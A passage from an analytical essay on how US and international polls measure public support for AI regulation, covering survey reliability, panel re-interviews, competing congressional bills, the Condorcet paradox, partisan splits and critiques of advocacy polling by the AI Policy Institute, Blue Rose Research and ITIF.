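combined reliability = 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*),

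which gives an *r* of about 0.54. One question alone would therefore contain about twice as much random error. Such errors largely cancel out in a national average, so the gain is greatest when researchers compare individuals or small groups.

Asking several questions also helps researchers notice when a word has changed its meaning. If answers about careful management stop correlating with answers about job losses, people may have started to think of something else when they hear "AI". Gnambs and Appel checked for this and found that answers to their three questions were related in roughly the same way in every year and country.

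When pollsters need to change a question, they can compare the old and new versions in a split-ballot experiment and use the difference to adjust the earlier figures. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment happens to provide this comparison for the American trend, because it shows what people said about AI alone before the 2023 survey dropped robots from its wording.

Few organisations have kept such surveys going. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that regularly tracked Americans' attitudes to AI over the long term. They considered Germany's MeMo:KI project perhaps the most thorough in any country. It surveyed 1,000 people each month, but ran only from 2020 to 2024. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics had begun asking about AI every two weeks. Dreksler and colleagues blamed the gaps partly on a lack of reliable long-term funding.

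### Asking the same people again

Most trackers question new people each time, so they show only the net change. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of Americans who totally agreed rose by 17 points, while "tend to agree" fell by 11, "don't know" by five and disagreement by one. The people who no longer said "don't know" may have gone straight to "totally agree", perhaps because something had alarmed them. Or they may have moved to "tend to agree", while 16% of the public moved from there to "totally agree". Both possibilities produce the same totals.

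Re-interviewing the same people would show which of these happened. It also makes estimates of change more precise, because lasting differences between people cancel out. If two rounds of answers have a correlation of *r*, the margin of error for the change is √(1 − *r*) times what it would be with two separate samples. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between spring and summer 2026 for views of AI's effect on the country, which would shrink the margin to 60% of its size with separate samples. Re-interviewing 775 people would be as precise as questioning two separate samples of about 2,150 each. Over five years the correlation would probably be lower and the gain smaller.

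The 775 Americans who answered Dreksler and colleagues in both 2018 and 2023 are therefore especially valuable. If they were typical of the original 2,000 respondents, about 90 of them said "don't know" in 2018, enough to give a rough idea of how such people answered in 2023. They may not be typical, since they make up only 39% of the original sample, and people who care about AI may have been easier to reach again.

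In April 2023, Dreksler and colleagues promised a report on how these people's answers had changed and how knowledge of AI was related to agreement. GovAI doesn't seem to have published either result.

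## What agreement can support in a policy argument

A member of Congress who wants to regulate AI can truthfully say that nine in ten Americans favour guardrails. How much this helps depends on why people favour guardrails and what the member needs from the public.

If people agree out of concern, some may reward a politician who acts and punish one who doesn't. If they agree out of awareness, they will probably listen to a proposal but may still decide it is a bad one. If they agree only because agreeing is easy, a legislator can expect at most that few people will object to the principle of managing AI.

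### What a legislator needs from voters

Introducing a bill takes very little public support. If opponents claim that Americans don't want AI regulated at all, a legislator can cite the 91% who agreed that it needs careful management, even if agreeing took little effort.

Defending a particular clause is harder. The sponsor of a bill that makes companies get approval before releasing a model has to explain why approval is better than an audit afterwards, and it helps if people already know enough to follow the argument. The University of Maryland's long briefing in 2025 suggests that most people are willing to weigh such arguments when someone sets them out.

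Concern matters most when a vote could hurt a legislator politically, perhaps because it angers a party leader or an industry that can pay for attack ads. She then needs voters who will notice her vote and remember it at the next election. The 2026 midterms suggest that general agreement is no substitute for concern, since only 1% of voters gave AI as the reason for their choice.

People also tend to promise more than they do. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans who said they were willing to vote against candidates over AI. The institute has publicly warned about AI's harms, so it has a reason to stress this result, but the bigger problem is that respondents can make this threat without having to act on it.

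In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared how many people said they would sign a petition with how many did. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and offered them a choice of Change.org petitions about automation and AI. Almost 43% said they would sign one, and about 3% did. The polling company allowed the link to the petition only on the last screen, when many people presumably just wanted to finish, so the gap may overstate how insincere the promises were. Battiston and colleagues point out that 3% of the American population would still mean 6.8 million signatures, but most Americans will never be offered a petition in a survey, as these respondents were.

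But if even 3% of voters switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would change by six points, which would decide many close races. A legislator in such a race may gain more from that 3% than from the 91% who agree with her in principle, if most of the 3% want the same thing.

### One consensus and three bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

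The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The regulator could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

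People who agree that AI requires careful management haven't expressed a view on any of this. The hospital pharmacist, who is used to medicines needing approval, might prefer the MONITOR Act. The warehouse worker might not care which bill passes, since none of these provisions would protect his job.

A bill can change direction and still claim the support of the same public consensus. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act in July wanted uniform national standards so that companies wouldn't face a patchwork of state rules. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Both versions are consistent with an answer in favor of guardrails.

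People who want regulation can also reject a bill that provides it because it overrides state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Supporters of weak bills can cite public agreement too. In October, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft that the AI company Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. He considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were. Anthropic could have cited the 91% in support of its draft as easily as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act could for their bill.

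Even if pollsters knew how everyone ranked the three bills, there might be no clear winner. Suppose 91 people in 100 prefer any of the bills to no law and rank the three as follows.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
| 30 | MONITOR | SAFE | FRONTIER |
| 30 | SAFE | FRONTIER | MONITOR |

FRONTIER beats MONITOR by 61 to 30, MONITOR beats SAFE by 61 to 30, and SAFE beats FRONTIER by 60 to 31. Whichever bill Congress passed, about two thirds of these people would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in the 18th century. It can't arise if everyone has an ideal level of strictness and prefers bills closer to it, because the favourite bill of the person whose ideal is in the middle then beats every other bill. But the 91% figure doesn't measure how strict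 that person wants the law to be.

Questions about single measures give lawmakers only limited guidance. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) gives results from 2,830 likely voters, who heard arguments for and against several measures. Of these voters, 76% supported a bill that would require safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems, and 58% supported one that would reduce companies' liability if they tested voluntarily. At least 34% must therefore have supported both. Supporting both is consistent, but Congress would have to decide whether to make the tests compulsory.

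Voters were more divided over who should make the rules. While 49% would let states regulate AI even if the federal government did too, 37% wanted federal law to override state law, and 14% were unsure. The change to the FRONTIER Act concerned this question, on which neither side had a majority.

### Preferences among regulatory options

The conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg published in July 2026 comes closer to measuring what kind of regulation people want. On the whole, respondents preferred safety to innovation. They also preferred rules developed by governments to those developed by technology firms, and international rules to national ones, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as strong as the one for safety.

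The seven countries also differed. The second column of the table shows average agreement that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Agreement | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Safety (weak) | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
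| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms (slight) | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety (weak) | No clear preference | International |

Two countries can agree about equally that AI needs regulation and still want different kinds. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was weak enough to be due to chance. They also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attributed to a difference in how people use rating scales. British respondents agreed almost as strongly, but they had one of the clearest preferences for safety and, unlike Chinese respondents, wanted international rules.

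Many people seem to have held their preferences lightly. When two proposals differed in who would develop the rules, only about 53% of choices went to the government. The order of the proposals had more influence than who would write the rules, since people picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. This doesn't bias the results, because the researchers assigned the features at random. The preference for government averaged only about three points overall, and it was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of proposals than in the first, so people may have largely formed it while taking the survey.

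Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation, the market and national freedom of action, fits badly with what people, including Americans, want. The evidence is good on safety but weak on national freedom of action, since Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

The experiment also cannot help Congress choose among its three bills. All three are national, aim at safety, and give the government the final say, so they would look almost the same on the three features that respondents compared. The bills differ in details that the researchers left out to keep the choices manageable.

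### Whether the agreement would survive party conflict

So far, general support for regulating AI has crossed party lines. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 85% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans and 79% of independents preferred guardrails to no regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) described more regulation of AI as one of the few issues with similar support in every party. Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between people's left-right position and their agreement that AI requires regulation.

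Some politicians have also worked together. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. In November, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act presented their plan as bipartisan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but by early December the draft still had only one Republican backer.

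Voters may agree across party lines partly because the parties haven't given them opposing positions to adopt. Battiston and colleagues tested what might happen if politicians argued about AI more. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned people to read either no statement or one of three by an invented politician. The politician promised that automation and AI would bring new jobs and higher productivity in one statement, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in another, and combined both views in the third. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced.

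Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. So politicians' arguments changed what people wanted, but not by much.

The optimistic statement lowered the share of people willing to sign any petition by three points, and the balanced one lowered it by 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement made no clear difference. Among people willing to sign something, the optimistic and balanced statements raised the share who chose the balanced petition. The statements did not widen the gap between optimists and pessimists. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention mainly among pessimists, and the pessimistic one increased worry about jobs mostly among optimists.

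Battiston and colleagues suggest this helps explain why politicians had said so little about AI. A party that hopes to win votes by dividing people gains little from an issue if its arguments make people more moderate and less active. The researchers also think parties can't yet tell who will gain or lose from AI, so they don't know which voters to court.

These results are only weak evidence that the agreement would last if the parties actually fought over AI. Respondents read a statement by a fictional politician, so they couldn't follow a leader they already trusted or turn against one they disliked. When YouGov asked about an invented law, familiar names were enough to divide Democrats and Republicans, and they might also divide people over AI.

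The experiment was also about jobs and the economy rather than dangerous AI systems, and it took place before AI became a campaign issue. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. The effect of one statement is weak evidence about the effect of a campaign that repeats its message for months.

Republicans and Democrats could keep agreeing that AI requires careful management even if they come to disagree about who should manage it, so the careful-management question may not show a partisan split. There are already signs of one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats preferred to let states keep their own rules by 57% to 32%, while 42% of Republicans wanted this and 45% wanted federal law to override state law. Annenberg found a similar gap when it asked whether the government had done too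 little. A legislator who relied only on the general figure could miss that a bill had lost one party's voters.

### Polls as advocacy

Many AI polls come from organisations that want a particular result. Their figures may still be accurate, but readers have reason to check what the pollster asked.

The AI Policy Institute says it teaches policymakers and the public about the urgent need for AI oversight. Its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, campaigns for policies to prepare the United States for advanced AI. In early 2026 the institute polled likely voters in ten closely contested House districts and eight states with competitive Senate races. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reported that 81% of respondents in each poll preferred guardrails, while 8% in the House districts and 6% in the Senate states preferred no regulation.

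The wording favoured guardrails. The institute described them as mandatory safety measures that would help stop people from making bioweapons with AI and prevent AI from escaping human control. It described the alternative as a lack of rules for AI systems and their makers, with users responsible for anything illegal. Respondents read about dangers that guardrails might prevent, but not about any benefits of going without them, such as cheaper products or faster medical research. The institute also offered no middle option, such as voluntary standards.

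Still, this question is much more informative than the careful-management one, because it includes a requirement for companies to act and examples of what the rules should prevent. The uneven wording probably isn't the main reason for the result, since support for compulsory safety tests was almost as high even though that question included the objection that the tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

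The press release goes further than the poll results. In it, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that voters are "deeply concerned" and that the country needs AI legislation now. In the House districts, 32% of respondents were "mostly concerned" about AI's risks, the answer closest to Beall's description, and 33% were only "somewhat concerned". None of the poll's 28 questions were about how soon Congress should act or how AI compared with other issues.

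In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, calls a survey by Blue Rose Research a messaging document for the Democratic Party. Blue Rose Research is the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor. Both organisations have an interest in the dispute. The last part of Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) is about which campaign videos win the most support for Democrats. ITIF opposes what it calls anti-business populism and recommends its own programme for workers who lose their jobs.

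ITIF's best criticism is of a question about the government's priorities. Respondents could choose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits, or incentives for those companies to keep innovating, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. Most respondents (58%) chose help for workers, 20% chose incentives, and 22% were unsure. ITIF rightly objects that the question makes the interests of workers and companies look completely opposed. Someone might want both. The drawbacks are also unequal, since one option limits companies' profits and the other eliminates people's jobs.

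ITIF made the question look more one-sided than it was by quoting only part of the option about incentives. It left out the words about America outcompeting the rest of the world in AI, which are the strongest argument for that option. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* included those words, but drew a much broader conclusion from the result, that the case for trickle-down economics had largely failed.

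ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of telling respondents that the economy is "rigged" and then presenting their agreement as a finding. But the question was balanced, though strongly worded. Blue Rose asked respondents whether their own view was closer to thinking that things in America are rigged for the elite, or that they are mostly fair and people who work hard can get ahead. Respondents chose the first view by 64% to 26%. Blue Rose asked this in December 2025, in a separate survey from its March 2026 questions on AI, so it can't have influenced the answers about AI.

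ITIF's charge of selective reporting is weaker still. ITIF says that Blue Rose led with the 69% of Americans who thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and buried the finding that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. Blue Rose printed both results on the same slide, under a heading stating that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF doesn't mention another result on that slide, which is that only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF treats the even split as the public's real opinion, but it chose the more favourable of two similar questions.

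ITIF missed two weaknesses that are at least as serious. Blue Rose found that 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year at all. Anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, so the first figure should be no higher than the second. Mentioning AI seems to have made people express more concern. Blue Rose also writes of a clear "mandate from voters", although AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in its own research. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year, but it started very low.

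ITIF is right that Blue Rose wanted to help Democrats and that its question about workers and profits was loaded. ITIF also concedes that people's economic worries are real, but it goes too far when it says we can learn nothing from the answers. The loaded question gives a poor estimate of how many people would put workers first given a fairer choice. But half of Trump's voters also chose help for workers, and only 24% of them chose incentives for companies, so the result wasn't just Democrats recognising their own party's message.

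### How much to ask of public opinion

People can want a result without having a view on how to achieve it. Few patients have a view on how many people a drug trial should include, but they still care whether their medicines are safe. They can reasonably want regulators to keep unsafe ones off the market and leave the method to people who know more about it. If polls counted only when the opinions were detailed, stable and tested against trade-offs, almost any poll could be dismissed, and the public would have no say on most technical subjects.

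If legislators listened only to people who can discuss AI policy in detail, they would exclude many people. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many issues. Legislators would probably also underestimate support for safety, because the people they listened to wouldn't be typical. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

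Those who object to the word "mandate" also have a good case. A politician who claims a mandate means that voters have chosen a course of action and will stand by it. People who agree that AI requires careful management haven't chosen one. Citing their answer as support for a licensing system, or for a weak bill, attributes to them an opinion they may not hold. It may also hurt the politician if she counts on 91% support and loses much of it once opponents start talking about prices or China.

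A very large majority agreeing that AI needs careful management can set a general aim for policy and make it hard for a politician to claim that the public wants no rules at all. That agreement can't settle whether requiring approval before an AI system's release is better than requiring an independent audit. To settle that, a legislator has to show how each would work and which dangers it would prevent, and then ask people about the actual proposal.

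### Rewriting an overstated claim

The AI Policy Institute's press release opens with the claim that the American public overwhelmingly favours "proactive federal oversight" of AI's risks. The institute could fix most of the problems with this claim by using its own results.

The institute polled likely voters in competitive districts and states, so "the American public" is too broad. The 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation, and neither option mentioned the federal government. The question about compulsory safety tests did describe a bill before Congress, so it is better evidence of support for a federal law. "Overwhelmingly" should give way to the figures, and readers need to know what the alternative was. The claim that support crosses party lines can stay, because the results bear it out. A version that the data support would read:

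In a January 2026 poll of likely voters in ten competitive House districts, 81% preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced AI models to no regulation, including 85% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. After hearing arguments on both sides, 76% supported a bill in Congress that would require safety tests before release, and 10% opposed it. The pollsters did not ask voters whether AI would affect their vote.
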